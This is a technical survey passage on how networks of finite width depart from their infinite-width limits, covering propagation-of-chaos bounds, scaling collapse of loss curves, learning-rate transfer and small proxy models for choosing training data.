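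Propagation of chaos may fail if the weights can grow without limit. An infinitely wide network contains even the rare neurons that start unusually well aligned with the target. With a suitable activation function, training can enlarge these neurons until they dominate the output. Glasgow and colleagues estimate that, for k* = 4, the infinite network then learns in time of order √D, while a network of realistic width needs time of order D. For D = 10,000, that is about 100 versus 10,000, ignoring constants. The neurons responsible make up about e^(−100) of the total, or 4 in 10⁴⁴, so no real network would contain one.

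### When the infinite-width loss falls fast enough

A later result gives a bound for all times without added noise. Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, used the fact that the local Hessian is at most a constant times the square root of the infinite-width network's reducible loss. As that loss falls, the neurons become more stable. The total amplification is then at most the exponential of a constant times

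S = ∫ √(loss) dt,

which is finite if the loss falls faster than t^(−2). This alone would still let the displacements grow as t/√N. But the lasting drift is in directions that hardly affect the output, and Glasgow and Bruna proved that the output gap stays small even though the neurons may keep moving apart, as they did in the earlier simulations.

If the loss falls as t^(−c) with c between 2 and 6, the squared output gap is at most of order N^(−c/6), up to logarithmic factors. For faster decay, the bound is of order 1/N. With c = 3, for example, halving the bound requires four times the width.

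The condition is hardest to meet on the tasks where width matters most. In the feature-learning model of Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, the infinite-width loss on hard tasks always falls more slowly than 1/t, so S is infinite and the theorem does not apply. This is consistent with Vyas and colleagues, who found that networks of different widths separate on harder datasets. But failing the condition does not prove that the networks must diverge.

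Even when S is finite, the bound can be too large to use. If the square root of the loss decays as exp(−t/100), S is 100, and the bound contains a factor of at least e^100. Glasgow and Bruna also require a short initial plateau, of order log D, to keep the width a power of D. The 2025 theorem covers much longer plateaus but requires the more restrictive conditions on the target.

### Time-dependent bounds in the kernel regime

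In the kernel regime, the outputs of infinitely wide networks with different random initializations follow a Gaussian process throughout training. Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, bounded the distance between this distribution and that of finite networks. For one test input, the squared distance is at most of order

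(log N)/N + (1 + t⁸)/(λ^r N^(r/4)),

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width NTK on the training set. The number r is at least 5 and can be larger if the network is wide enough.

The factor t⁸ comes from rare initializations in which the kernel may be nearly singular. Mosig García and colleagues do not know whether such rapid growth can really occur. With a large enough r, their bound covers training times that grow as any fixed power of N, but not exponentially long times. A larger r may not help for a given network, however. With N = 10,000, λ = 1 and r = 5, the second term reaches 1 at about t = 4. Raising r to 20 would extend this to about t = 316, but if λ were 0.1, the factor λ^(−r) would cancel the whole gain.

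In a test at t = 10, they trained 10,000 networks at each of several widths between 2 and 256 on a single example. The distance to the Gaussian process fell roughly as a power of the width. The proof requires a bounded, smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, although they expect the result to hold for ReLU too.

### Deep networks, Adam and natural data

All these theorems apply to networks with one hidden layer. Mosig García and colleagues leave deep and attention-based networks for future work. Glasgow and Bruna cite studies of propagation of chaos in residual networks and transformers. In the transformer studies, however, the particles are the input tokens, so the results concern long inputs rather than wide layers.

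The theorems also cover only gradient descent and its variants with noise or momentum. Large language models are usually trained with Adam, whose step sizes depend on past gradients, so the equations for the displacements would need extra variables.

The detailed results of Glasgow, Wu and Bruna also assume a target built from a few teacher neurons, and their single-index application uses Gaussian inputs. Glasgow and Bruna allow more general data but tested their condition on the loss only in synthetic examples. For images and text, nobody has a comparable guarantee of how long a network of a given width will stay close to its infinite-width limit.

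## Growing width and training time together (2025 to 2026)

In practice, developers train larger models for longer and don't try to keep them close to the infinite-width limit. The Chinchilla experiments found that a language model makes the best use of computation at about 20 training tokens per parameter, whatever its size. At fixed depth, doubling the width N roughly quadruples the number of parameters and so calls for about four times as many training tokens.

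*From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) distinguishes the fixed-time limit, in which width grows but training time does not, from a joint limit, in which the training horizon T grows with the width. The two limits describe different families of models, and in the fixed-time family the widest models have barely started to train for their size. In the joint limit, the loss follows a power law in training time only while T is too short to reach the slowest modes that a network of that width can resolve.

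### Loss curves that coincide after rescaling

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, studied the joint limit in transformers with three blocks, widths from 768 to 2,048 and about 10 to 80 million parameters. They used μP and the Adam optimizer. They trained some models on greyscale CIFAR-5M images, represented as sequences of 1,024 pixels, to predict each pixel's brightness from the pixels before it. They trained others to predict the next character in records of chess games.

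To decide how long to train each size, they first trained every model at a constant learning rate and recorded which size had the lowest loss for each amount of computation. They then fitted a power law to these results to get the compute-optimal horizon t*(p) for a model with p parameters. For chess, t* grew as p^1.02.

They then measured training time as a fraction x of the horizon and divided each model's reducible loss by its final value:

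ℓ(x, p) = (L(x t*, p) − L₀) / (L(t*, p) − L₀),

where L₀ is the estimated irreducible loss. Every curve must end at 1, but the definition doesn't force the curves to agree earlier. They nearly coincided throughout training, a pattern that Qiu and colleagues call scaling collapse.

Two quantities measure how good the agreement is:

- The collapse deviation Δ(x) is the standard deviation of ℓ(x, p) over model sizes and random seeds, divided by its mean.
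- The noise floor σ(x, p) is the standard deviation of the reducible loss over seeds at one model size, divided by its mean.

At a constant learning rate, Δ was about as large as σ for most of training, so most of the variation came from seeds rather than model size. When the learning rate decayed to zero, Δ fell below σ, which Qiu and colleagues call supercollapse. In some cases it stayed below σ for the whole second half of training.

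Normalised loss curves from models of different sizes can agree better than raw curves from repeated runs of one model, because each normalised curve is divided by its own final loss. A run with an unusually high loss midway usually ends with a high loss too, so the division cancels much of the deviation. If the relative fluctuations midway and at the end both have size σ and their correlation is ρ, the normalised loss has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)), which is below σ whenever ρ exceeds one half. Learning-rate decay raises the correlation because small steps add little new noise. Supercollapse makes the shapes of curves easy to compare, but the raw losses still vary between seeds as much as before.

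The transformers' widths differed by less than a factor of three. Seven-layer fully connected networks with widths from 384 to 2,048 also showed supercollapse on an artificial regression task. When Qiu and colleagues varied the transformers' depth instead, the curves were still close together but shifted slightly between sizes.

### Why the curves coincide

The explanation starts from the kind of two-term formula that Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan fitted to convolutional networks, with the number of parameters in place of width:

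L(t, p) = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν),

in units that make the constant multipliers 1. It fitted the CIFAR-5M curves well at a constant learning rate, once Qiu and colleagues left out the first billion tokens.

Computation is proportional to tp. At a fixed budget, a model with 1 percent more parameters must therefore train for about 1 percent less time. This lowers the size term in proportion to νp^(−ν) and raises the time term in proportion to μt^(−μ). At the best allocation the two effects cancel:

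μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν), or t^(−μ) = r p^(−ν), with r = ν/μ.

The compute-optimal horizon is therefore t* = r^(−1/μ) p^r. At a fraction x of this horizon, the time term is r x^(−μ) p^(−ν), so the reducible loss is (r x^(−μ) + 1) p^(−ν). Dividing by its value at x = 1 removes p altogether:

ℓ(x) = (r x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1).

A horizon that is a constant multiple of t* also gives collapse, with a different constant in place of r, but a horizon that scales as any other power of p does not. Qiu and colleagues proved that when the loss contains more than two terms, compute-optimal training balances the largest ones and the rest become negligible as models grow. The collapse is then exact only in the limit of large models.

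With a decaying learning rate, the loss no longer follows this formula. Gradient noise adds an excess loss roughly proportional to the learning rate and to the gradient variance. Qiu and colleagues found that this variance, relative to the reducible loss, depended on x but hardly on model size. Changing the schedule therefore multiplies every model's reducible loss by nearly the same factor at each x, so the curves still coincide.

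### A constant factor above the infinite-size loss

The formula also gives the distance from the infinite-size limit. An infinitely large model trained for the same time t has only the time term. At the compute-optimal horizon, this is r p^(−ν), while the finite model's reducible loss is (r + 1) p^(−ν). The finite model's loss is therefore larger by a factor of

1 + 1/r,

which does not depend on p. Earlier in training, at fraction x, the factor is 1 + x^μ/r.

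*Neural Scaling Universality* gives plausible exponents for language models. The models' loss falls towards a floor as t^(−1/3), and the contributions of width and depth to that floor fall as 1/N and 1/L. If depth grows in proportion to width, the parameter count p grows as N³, so ν is also 1/3. Then r is 1, and the best horizon is proportional to p, as in the Chinchilla experiments. The table shows the result.

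| Fraction of training x | Reducible loss relative to its final value | Reducible loss relative to an infinitely large model at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.5 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

Every model in such a family ends with twice the reducible loss of an infinitely large model trained for the same time. A model with a thousand times as many parameters as another trains a thousand times as long and ends with a tenth of the reducible loss. Training the infinitely large model a thousand times as long also cuts its reducible loss to a tenth, so the ratio is still 2.

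Under scaling collapse, models therefore still diverge from the infinite-size limit, but in a regular way. Qiu and colleagues contrast scaling collapse with the gradual divergence that Vyas and colleagues found, and write that the joint limit preserves consistency throughout training. This consistency applies to each model's relative progress. Larger models leave the infinite-size curve later than smaller ones, but at the same fraction of their training.

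If t stays fixed while p grows, the factor approaches 1, which recovers the fixed-time limit. If t grows faster than p^r, the factor grows without bound. Compute-optimal training lies on the border between these cases, much as t = √N did in the random-rate example.

The factor depends on extrapolating a fitted formula to infinite size. In the experiments that varied only width, this limit is an infinitely wide network with three blocks, so L₀ includes any loss that more blocks could have removed.

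### Larger models, images and evaluation scores

The first experiments were small, and most of the image models made more than one pass over their data. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested language models in which width, depth, batch size and weight decay all changed with scale. Curves for models from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters roughly coincided at 20 tokens per parameter, although the largest used about a thousand times as much computation as the smallest.

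For their curves to coincide, the models had to share three settings: the number of tokens per parameter, the shape of the learning-rate schedule and the fraction of training over which the AdamW optimizer in effect averages its updates. This fraction is 1/(ηλT), where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and T is the number of training steps. The published curves of Meta's Llama 2 models do not coincide, because both this fraction and the number of tokens per parameter varied between model sizes.

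Bergsma and colleagues then trained a family called Celerity, with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, at 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter. The curves coincided closely at 80, so collapse does not require the compute-optimal ratio. With the exponents in the table, and r equal to 1 at 20 tokens per parameter, the final loss would be 2.6 times the infinite-size loss at 80 tokens per parameter and 3.3 times at 234. Longer training moves every model in the family further from the infinite-size limit by the same factor.

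At 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models' training losses fell below the common curve late in training. Their losses on held-out text stayed in line with projections, so the extra improvement was specific to the training data.

Bergsma and colleagues divided the total training loss by its final value without first subtracting the irreducible loss, because this aligned their curves best. Qiu and colleagues had found that subtracting it was essential, and their formula gives an exact collapse only when it is subtracted. Both studies found that the curves collapse, but their explanations do not fully agree.

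Collapse also occurs in models that generate images. In *ABRA*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained text-to-image diffusion transformers, which learn to turn random noise into pictures, with 60 million to 2 billion parameters. Training was most compute-efficient at about 200 image tokens per parameter. The difference between model sizes fell to the noise floor within the first 15 percent of training and stayed there.

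That test is less demanding than it sounds. Chickering and colleagues measured the noise floor only for models with up to 250 million parameters, and diffusion losses are so noisy that real differences between sizes could easily fall below the floor. They also doubled the batch size whenever they doubled the number of parameters, so larger models saw more images but trained for about the same number of steps.

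Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, used collapse to forecast the loss over whole training runs. A scaling law fitted to smaller models predicts a large model's final loss, and the common curve predicts the loss at earlier points in training. From models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5 percent throughout the run.

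They also forecast the loss of MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 80 billion for each token. The forecast used smaller models from the same family, Microsoft's own scaling law for final losses and three of MAI-Base-2's early checkpoints. Over a 130-fold increase in computation, it was never off by more than 0.68 percent, and it was within 0.3 percent for the final loss. By Microsoft's fitted law, further scaling could remove only about 13 percent of that final loss, so the final error is about 2 percent of the removable part.

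Bu and colleagues also tested LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. After they transformed the scores and rescaled them in the same way as the loss, models of different sizes followed a single curve on each test. The overall size of the weights also followed a common curve, as did several measures of image quality in models trained on both text and images.

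For these results, Bu and colleagues used a more flexible rescaling that dropped an initial stretch of training and fitted the amount to subtract from the loss instead of using the irreducible loss. With the original rescaling, the average error of the 7-billion-parameter forecast rose from 0.16 to 1.06 percent. They also recommend models of at least 2 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, or 1 billion at 100, so the method is least dependable for the small models that need the least compute to train. The method still worked fairly well for public language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. On one collection of training text, the average error was between 0.3 and 1.3 percent, depending on the test set, and the largest error was 6.9 percent.

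### What a break in the collapse reveals

A normalised curve that separates from the others can reveal a poor scaling choice before that choice has much effect on the loss. In the chess experiment, Qiu and colleagues made the training horizon grow as p^1.2 instead of p^1.02. Over an eightfold range of parameters, this gives the largest model about 45 percent too much training relative to the smallest. The losses got only slightly worse, but the normalised curves separated clearly, with the larger models' curves lower.

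The curves are so sensitive because their shape changes in direct proportion to an error in the horizon. The loss is at a minimum at the optimal horizon, so a small error raises it only in proportion to the error's square. With μ = ν = 1/3, a model trained 45 percent longer than is optimal for its size has a reducible loss only 0.2 percent higher than the best model with the same computation, but a tenth of the way through training, its normalised loss is 2.3 percent too low.

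A badly scaled learning rate has a similar effect. In the fully connected networks, Qiu and colleagues replaced μP with a single learning rate for all widths. The curves no longer coincided, even at small widths where both schemes gave almost identical final losses.

Collapse can also reveal faults in a single run. When Bergsma and colleagues trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters, its smoothed loss visibly rose only after 90 percent of training. Comparing its curve with that of a 500-million-parameter model showed that the problem had begun at about 60 percent, when the job restarted on a different hardware allocation. The cause was a numerical error in the loss code that occurred only at certain batch sizes. After they fixed it and resumed from an earlier point, the run followed the smaller model's curve closely.

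They used the same idea to end tuning runs early. They aligned the first part of each large run with a curve predicted from 111-million-parameter models, which let them choose a nearly optimal weight decay after 30 percent of training at 1.7 billion parameters and after 10 percent at 3.3 billion.

However, a good collapse does not prove that the settings are good. Bergsma and colleagues call collapse a signature of compute-efficient training, but Bu and colleagues also obtained it with learning rates and weight decays from 0.25 to 2.5 times their best values. A break in the collapse suggests that some setting has not scaled consistently, but the curves can still coincide if every model in a family has the same flaw.

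### Matching curves do not mean matching functions

Models on the same normalised curve have different raw losses, so they cannot all have learned the same function. In the example with r = 1, a model a thousand times larger has a tenth of the reducible loss at every fraction of training, so it must make different predictions on at least some inputs. Even equal raw losses would not show that models had learned the same function, which is why Vyas and colleagues also compared outputs on individual examples.

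Even when evaluation scores collapse onto one curve, two models with the same accuracy may answer different questions correctly. The image models also show that a family's strengths can shift with size even when its loss curves coincide. Chickering and colleagues found that the best number of training tokens per parameter rose with scale for two measures of how closely generated images resemble real ones, but fell for a measure of how well an image matches its description. Training every size at 200 tokens per parameter therefore keeps the allocation balanced for the loss but lets it drift from the best allocation for these other measures.

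### Learning rates for longer training

A narrow model can still be useful for choosing a wide model's learning rate even when the two compute different functions. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, studied how long this remains true in a linear network with one trainable matrix, trained with full batches on a fixed set of examples.

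Since each step multiplies the error in a mode by 1 − ηλ, a larger learning rate η speeds up the slowest mode but makes the fastest one overshoot. After many steps, whichever mode shrinks least determines the loss, so the best learning rate makes the fastest and slowest modes shrink equally:

η = 2/(λ_max + λ_min), with both errors shrinking by a factor of q = (λ_max − λ_min)/(λ_max + λ_min) per step.

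In Sakai and Imaizumi's simulations, the eigenvalues at infinite width were 1.75, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The best learning rate over a long horizon was therefore 1, with q = 0.75, and training would diverge at learning rates above 1.14. The largest eigenvalue sets the stability limit, but the best learning rate also depends on the smallest one. This complicates the explanation by Noci and colleagues, who attribute learning-rate transfer to sharpness.

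At width N, the eigenvalues differ from their infinite-width values by order 1/√N, and so does the best learning rate. Sakai and Imaizumi compared two consequences of this after T steps:

- The best achievable loss differs from its infinite-width value by an amount of order T q^(2T−1)/√N.
- An infinitely wide network that uses the narrow network's best learning rate has an extra loss of order T² q^(2T−2)/N.

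The second quantity is the extra loss from not retuning the learning rate. Its ratio to the first is of order T/(q√N), which goes to zero if T grows more slowly than √N. The learning rate can then transfer well even though the losses at the two widths still differ. The condition resembles the t√(κ/N) rule for relative deviations in the kernel regime, because in both cases small differences in speed build up over many steps.

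This condition is sufficient, but the proof does not show that transfer fails for longer training. The simulations do not test the boundary either, because the number of training steps grew only from 5 to 16 while the width grew from 256 to about a million. At a fixed depth and batch size, the number of steps in compute-optimal training grows roughly as N², far beyond what the theorem covers.

It is also not enough for the best learning rate to approach a limit as width grows. If all the eigenvalues are equal at infinite width, the right learning rate removes the whole learnable error in one step. At finite width, both the loss gap and the extra loss from not retuning are then of order N^(−T), so their ratio does not vanish. The extra loss is tiny in absolute terms, but tuning the wide network directly would reduce the loss by an amount comparable to the entire effect of width.

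Bietti, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer for Gradient Descent in Sketched Linear Regression* (2026), analysed a linear model whose width is its number of features. They proved that transfer in this sense always works at a fixed horizon. When T and N grow together, T must again stay small enough relative to N, and the rates depend on the eigenvalues and the target. The eigenvalues in this model extend down towards zero, so the best learning rate approaches the limit of stability, as expected from the formula above when λ_min is near zero.

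Sakai and Imaizumi compare networks trained for the same number of steps. In practice, a small model usually trains for less time than the large one, so its learning rate must also be corrected for the training length T. Bu and colleagues recommend scaling the peak learning rate as 1/√T, which reduces it tenfold when training is a hundred times as long. For the same increase, the T^(−0.573) scaling used for Microsoft's models reduces it about fourteenfold, and the 1/T scaling used for one public family of language models reduces it a hundredfold. The loss curves coincided in all three cases, so collapse alone cannot determine which correction is best.

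## What narrow models miss: hard examples, rare directions and small models as proxies

A learning rate tuned on a narrow network often suits a wide one, even when the wide one reaches a much lower loss. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) proposes that a few directions in each layer account for most of the improvement during training, and that they contribute almost the same amount at every width. The paper attributes the advantage of wider networks to the many other directions, which hardly affect the best learning rate. If so, a narrow model is a good guide only to what networks learn through those few directions.

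### Dividing the loss among directions

Ghosh and colleagues first smoothed out the oscillations that large learning rates cause by replacing the weights at each step with a running average that favours recent steps. A linear approximation to the change in loss is accurate along this smoother path. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to one layer's weight matrix W, and δW is the change in W during a step, the layer changes the loss by about tr(GᵀδW), the sum of the products of matching entries of G and δW. Summed over layers and steps, this estimate was almost identical to the true fall in loss.

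To divide each layer's contribution among directions, they formed the alignment matrix

S = ½(GᵀδW + δWᵀG).

Its eigenvalues sum to tr(GᵀδW), so each eigenvalue is the part of the loss change that comes from one direction. The top-k loss change is the sum of the k eigenvalues with the largest absolute values, selected in every layer and at every step. The residual is the rest of the loss change.

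In plain gradient descent δW = −ηG, so S = −ηGᵀG, and each direction contributes in proportion to the square of its singular value in the gradient. A moderately uneven gradient therefore produces very uneven learning. If the singular values are 3, 1 and 0.5, the contributions are in the ratio 9 : 1 : 0.25, and the first direction supplies 88 percent of the improvement.

### The part that hardly depends on width

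In the main experiment, Ghosh and colleagues trained four-layer transformers modelled on Meta's Llama, with widths from 128 to 2,048, using μP and Adam for one pass over WikiText-103. With k = 60, the top-k loss fell along nearly the same curve at every width and accounted for most of the improvement. The residual improved with width, mostly late in training. Sixty directions are almost half of those available at width 128 but only 3 percent at width 2,048, so the wide networks' extra gains came from many small contributions.

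The part of the loss that width can reduce fell as N^(−0.52), so doubling the width removed about 30 percent of it. For networks with one hidden layer trained on CIFAR-10, the exponent was −0.77, a reduction of about 41 percent per doubling, and fewer directions accounted for most of the learning. These exponents, like those Vyas and colleagues fitted, come from a limited range of widths.

The residual can affect the loss while barely changing the best learning rate, provided it is nearly flat as a function of the learning rate. If the top-k loss has curvature τ around its minimum and the slope of the residual never exceeds ε, adding the residual moves the best learning rate by at most ε/τ. In the transformers, the residual was flatter than the top-k loss near the minimum, and using the learning rate tuned at width 128 for every width gave almost the same loss as tuning each width separately.

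The linear network of Sakai and Imaizumi is a simple case of the same separation, because its best learning rate over a long run depends only on the sum of the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Suppose finite width raises the largest eigenvalue from 1.75 to 1.80 and lowers the smallest from 0.25 to 0.20. The sum is unchanged, so the best learning rate is still 1. But the errors in these two modes are multiplied by 0.80 at each step instead of 0.75, so after 16 steps the squared errors are about eight times as large as they would have been without these shifts.

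The evidence for the explanation is qualitative. To compare learning rates, Ghosh and colleagues chose k with an algorithm that looks for a stable top part and a flat residual, so the experiments show that such a division exists but don't explain why training produces it. They also recomputed the directions at every step, separately for each network, so two networks with equal top-k losses may not have learned the same things. In GPT-2-style transformers trained on a billion tokens of web text, the pattern was similar but less clean, and it broke down at small learning rates in narrow networks.

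### Easy and hard examples

The same method can divide up the loss on a single example. Let ψ_ij be the total change in the loss on example i that came from the direction ranked j, added up over training. Ghosh and colleagues defined the Mean Component Index of the example as

MCI_i = Σ_j j |ψ_ij| / Σ_j |ψ_ij|,

the average rank of the directions through which the network learned it. An example learned entirely through the top direction has an index of 1.

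In a CIFAR-10 network of width 128, the average index was about 12.9. Most images had a lower index, and a few had a much higher one. The images with the lowest values were simple ones of aeroplanes, which the network learned early. Those with the highest values were more complex, came from several classes, and remained poorly learned.

Networks of different widths and random seeds largely agreed on which images had the lowest indices but agreed less on which had the highest, especially when one network was narrow. The best learning rate for the 25 percent of test images with the lowest indices was nearly the same at every width and close to the best rate for the whole test set. For the 5 percent with the highest indices, the best rate fell as width increased, and the rate tuned on the narrowest network was noticeably worse for wide ones.

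An average over all the images can easily hide a change on the hardest ones. If a poorly chosen learning rate raises the loss on the hardest 5 percent by 0.2, the overall average rises by only 0.01. Vyas and colleagues found that wide networks make similar predictions on individual examples, but a small group of hard examples could still behave differently.

The ranking came from a single network of width 128, trained for 100 passes over randomly altered images. Some of the hardest images may be ambiguous or mislabelled, and learning those differently is not necessarily a fault. Ghosh and colleagues left running the same test on language models to future work.

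### Directions a narrow network leaves out

Girardin, Troiani and colleagues (2026), in *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks*, analysed a network in which the part a narrow model misses is explicit. The network has one hidden layer, and each neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs, so the output is determined by a matrix whose rank is at most the number of neurons, N. The target has a matrix of the same kind, whose i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−γ), so it depends strongly on a few directions and weakly on many others.

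At the minimum of the regularized training loss, the network's matrix is a noisy copy of the target's that keeps at most the N largest eigenvalues. With enough data, the remaining error comes from the directions beyond the first N and falls as N^(−(2γ−1)). For γ = 1.25, a network with one neuron leaves about a quarter of the target's variance unexplained, and one with ten neurons leaves 1.5 percent. But the ten-neuron network does not capture the eleventh direction at all, so its predictions would be useless on inputs that vary mainly in that direction, despite its low average error.

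The random-feature model has a similar limit on the number of modes, but its features are fixed. Here training aligns the features with the strongest directions of the target. Feature learning therefore makes good use of a small width, but it does not remove the limit.

When data is limited, wider networks can do worse. With P examples, D input dimensions, noisy labels and weak regularization, the error starts to rise once the width N exceeds roughly (P/D)^(1/(2γ)), because the extra neurons fit noise. For 1,000 examples per input dimension and γ = 1.25, this point is about 16 neurons if the constants are 1. The calculation uses methods from statistical physics and is not a proof, but it closely matched trained networks with 400 input dimensions.

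*Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) examined targets without a long tail, using artificial functions that depend on only a few directions or inputs. Under μP, the number of training examples networks needed stopped depending on width beyond a certain threshold. Under the standard parameterization, that number kept varying with width, which the study attributes to poorly chosen hyperparameters. So a narrow network may miss nothing important on a task with a few strong directions, even though each increase in width can add something on a task with a long tail.

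### Optimizers that spread learning over more directions

The optimizer also affects how much of the learning is the same at every width. Muon, a recent alternative to Adam for hidden layers, makes the singular values of each update nearly equal. If we ignore momentum, each direction contributes in proportion to the gradient's singular value instead of its square. With singular values of 3, 1 and 0.5, the first direction's share drops from 88 to 67 percent and the third's rises from 2 to 11 percent.

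When Ghosh and colleagues trained the Llama-style models with Muon, only about the first 10 directions contributed the same amount at every width. For larger k, the top k directions contributed less in wider networks, even though those networks improved more in total. The best learning rate changed with width, and the rate tuned at width 128 gave a visibly higher loss in the widest networks. Muon still performed better than Adam overall.

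A related optimizer, Dion, lets the user set how many directions it equalizes. When Ghosh and colleagues increased this number in proportion to width, the results resembled Muon's. When they capped it at 128, the learning rate tuned on the narrowest network worked almost perfectly for the wider ones. This supports the idea that equalizing many directions makes transfer less reliable. But the capped version lost some performance at large widths, and its top-k losses were less stable than Adam's.

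In the GPT-2-style models, the best learning rate for Muon again drifted, but the loss was so insensitive to the learning rate that transferring it raised the loss only slightly. A drifting optimum is therefore harmful only if the loss rises steeply around it.

### Tasks on which narrow models mislead

Ghosh and colleagues introduced the test for fast transfer that Sakai and Imaizumi later applied to longer training. Transfer is fast if the extra loss from not retuning the learning rate shrinks faster with width than the loss gap between narrow and infinitely wide networks. Near a minimum, an error in the learning rate raises the loss in proportion to the square of the error. So if the loss gap falls with width N as N^(−α) and the error in the learning rate falls as N^(−β), transfer is fast when 2β is greater than α. Ghosh and colleagues proved that this is also the condition under which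 tuning a narrow network and then training a wide one uses computation more efficiently than tuning at a single width.

Regression with random features meets the condition. The loss gap and the error in the best regularization strength both fall as 1/N, so the extra loss from transfer falls as 1/N².

Learning rate transfer may not help with networks that have one hidden layer, even under μP. One task was to classify points in 64 dimensions as inside or outside a ball that contained half of the data. Networks with one hidden layer need to be very wide to represent this boundary. The best learning rate kept drifting as width increased, and the error in it fell only about as fast as the square root of the loss gap, so transfer had no clear advantage over direct tuning.

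The results were more misleading on another task, where the target depended on the combined size of 15 of the 64 inputs. As width increased, the best learning rate settled towards about 0.1, which would normally convince an experimenter that it had converged. At width 8,192 it jumped to a different value, and the earlier rate was clearly worse for wider networks.

The jump occurred because the curve of loss against learning rate had two low points, and the width determined which was lower. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that each corresponds to a different way of learning. First-layer weights can rotate and grow, while output weights can only change how much each neuron contributes to the output. Dividing the output layer's learning rate by 50 left roughly one low point, made transfer more stable and lowered the loss. Checking several small widths would not have revealed the problem, but plotting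 the whole curve instead of only its minimum might have given a warning.

### Choosing training data with small models

Developers also use small models to choose training data for large ones. A small model can be useful for this even if it predicts the large model's loss badly, because it only has to rank the candidate datasets correctly. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) stresses that experiments on small models alone cannot establish whether their results hold at a larger scale, so someone has to check them there.

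Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested whether small models can be used to predict which text collection will produce the better large model. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 collections, at 100 tokens per parameter, and compared them by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. In about 80 percent of pairs of collections, the one that gave the better 150-million-parameter model also gave the better large model. Guessing would be right in 50 percent. Eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes did no better for the same amount of computation.

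The reliability of small models varied greatly between tests. They predicted the ranking of datasets on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, even fairly large models did little better than chance. Part of the difference is statistical, because a test cannot rank datasets whose effects are smaller than the variation between random seeds. On two programming tests, small models could not yet solve the problems, so their accuracy could not rank the datasets, but the probability they gave to correct answers put about 80 percent of pairs in the right order.

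The learning rate can reverse such rankings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 datasets and tuned the large models separately for each one, as a developer would. When the small models were trained at standard learning rates, their rankings had a correlation below 0.75 with those from the tuned large models. At much lower rates, the correlation rose above 0.92. In one comparison, slightly increasing a small model's learning rate changed which of two versions of the same dataset looked better.

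Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the curvature of the loss. With very small steps, a dataset's benefit depends mainly on how well its gradients match those of the validation data, while larger steps add curvature effects that differ between datasets and models. Training at a hundredth of the usual rate for the same number of steps may also help because it covers only the early part of the training path, where models of different sizes agree best. The method could therefore miss a dataset whose advantage appears late, although the high correlations suggest that this was uncommon among the 23 datasets.

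These experiments varied total model size, with depth and training length changing along with width. But Wang and colleagues have a theorem about width alone for random-feature models. If the width is above some threshold and the learning rate is small enough, the ranking of two datasets very probably matches their ranking at infinite width. The closer the two datasets are in quality, the wider the model presumably has to be.

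### Effects on individual predictions

Even if small models correctly rank datasets by average performance, the data may affect different predictions in small and large models. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten data distributions and measured how closely their losses rose and fell together. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally tracked those of models with 760 million, which used 175 times as much computation. On some tests this was true even when the small model's accuracy was no better than guessing.

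Models with 40 million parameters tracked the large ones poorly on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA. On individual examples, the 57-million-parameter models agreed well with the large ones on most of HellaSwag but less well on SQuAD. How reliably a small model can stand in for a large one therefore depends on the test as well as the gap in size.

Khaddaj and colleagues also used image networks of different widths to estimate how much each training image affects each prediction. They then checked how well each network's estimates predicted the largest network's losses after training on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.21 with estimates from the largest network itself and 0.19 with estimates from networks up to 1,000 times smaller. The narrow networks' estimates were almost as informative as the wide network's, but both predicted individual outcomes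 poorly. A better estimation method might reveal differences that this one was too noisy to detect.

### Which rule does a network adopt?

Training data often fit more than one rule, and the rules may disagree only on unusual inputs. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether networks of different widths still adopt the same rule late in training. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest evidence in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, where they trained hundreds of small transformers with different random seeds.

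In one task, the transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. When Zhao and colleagues varied width separately from depth, the successful group appeared at a width of 128, and its share of the runs grew gradually as the networks became wider. A researcher who trained only one network at each width could therefore mistake a change in the probability of success for a sudden new ability.

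In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on a counting task, increasing width sometimes made success less likely, while increasing depth made it more likely. They used the same peak learning rate for all widths, so part of the width effect may have arisen because that rate suited some widths better than others. A model that failed may not have learned a specific alternative rule.

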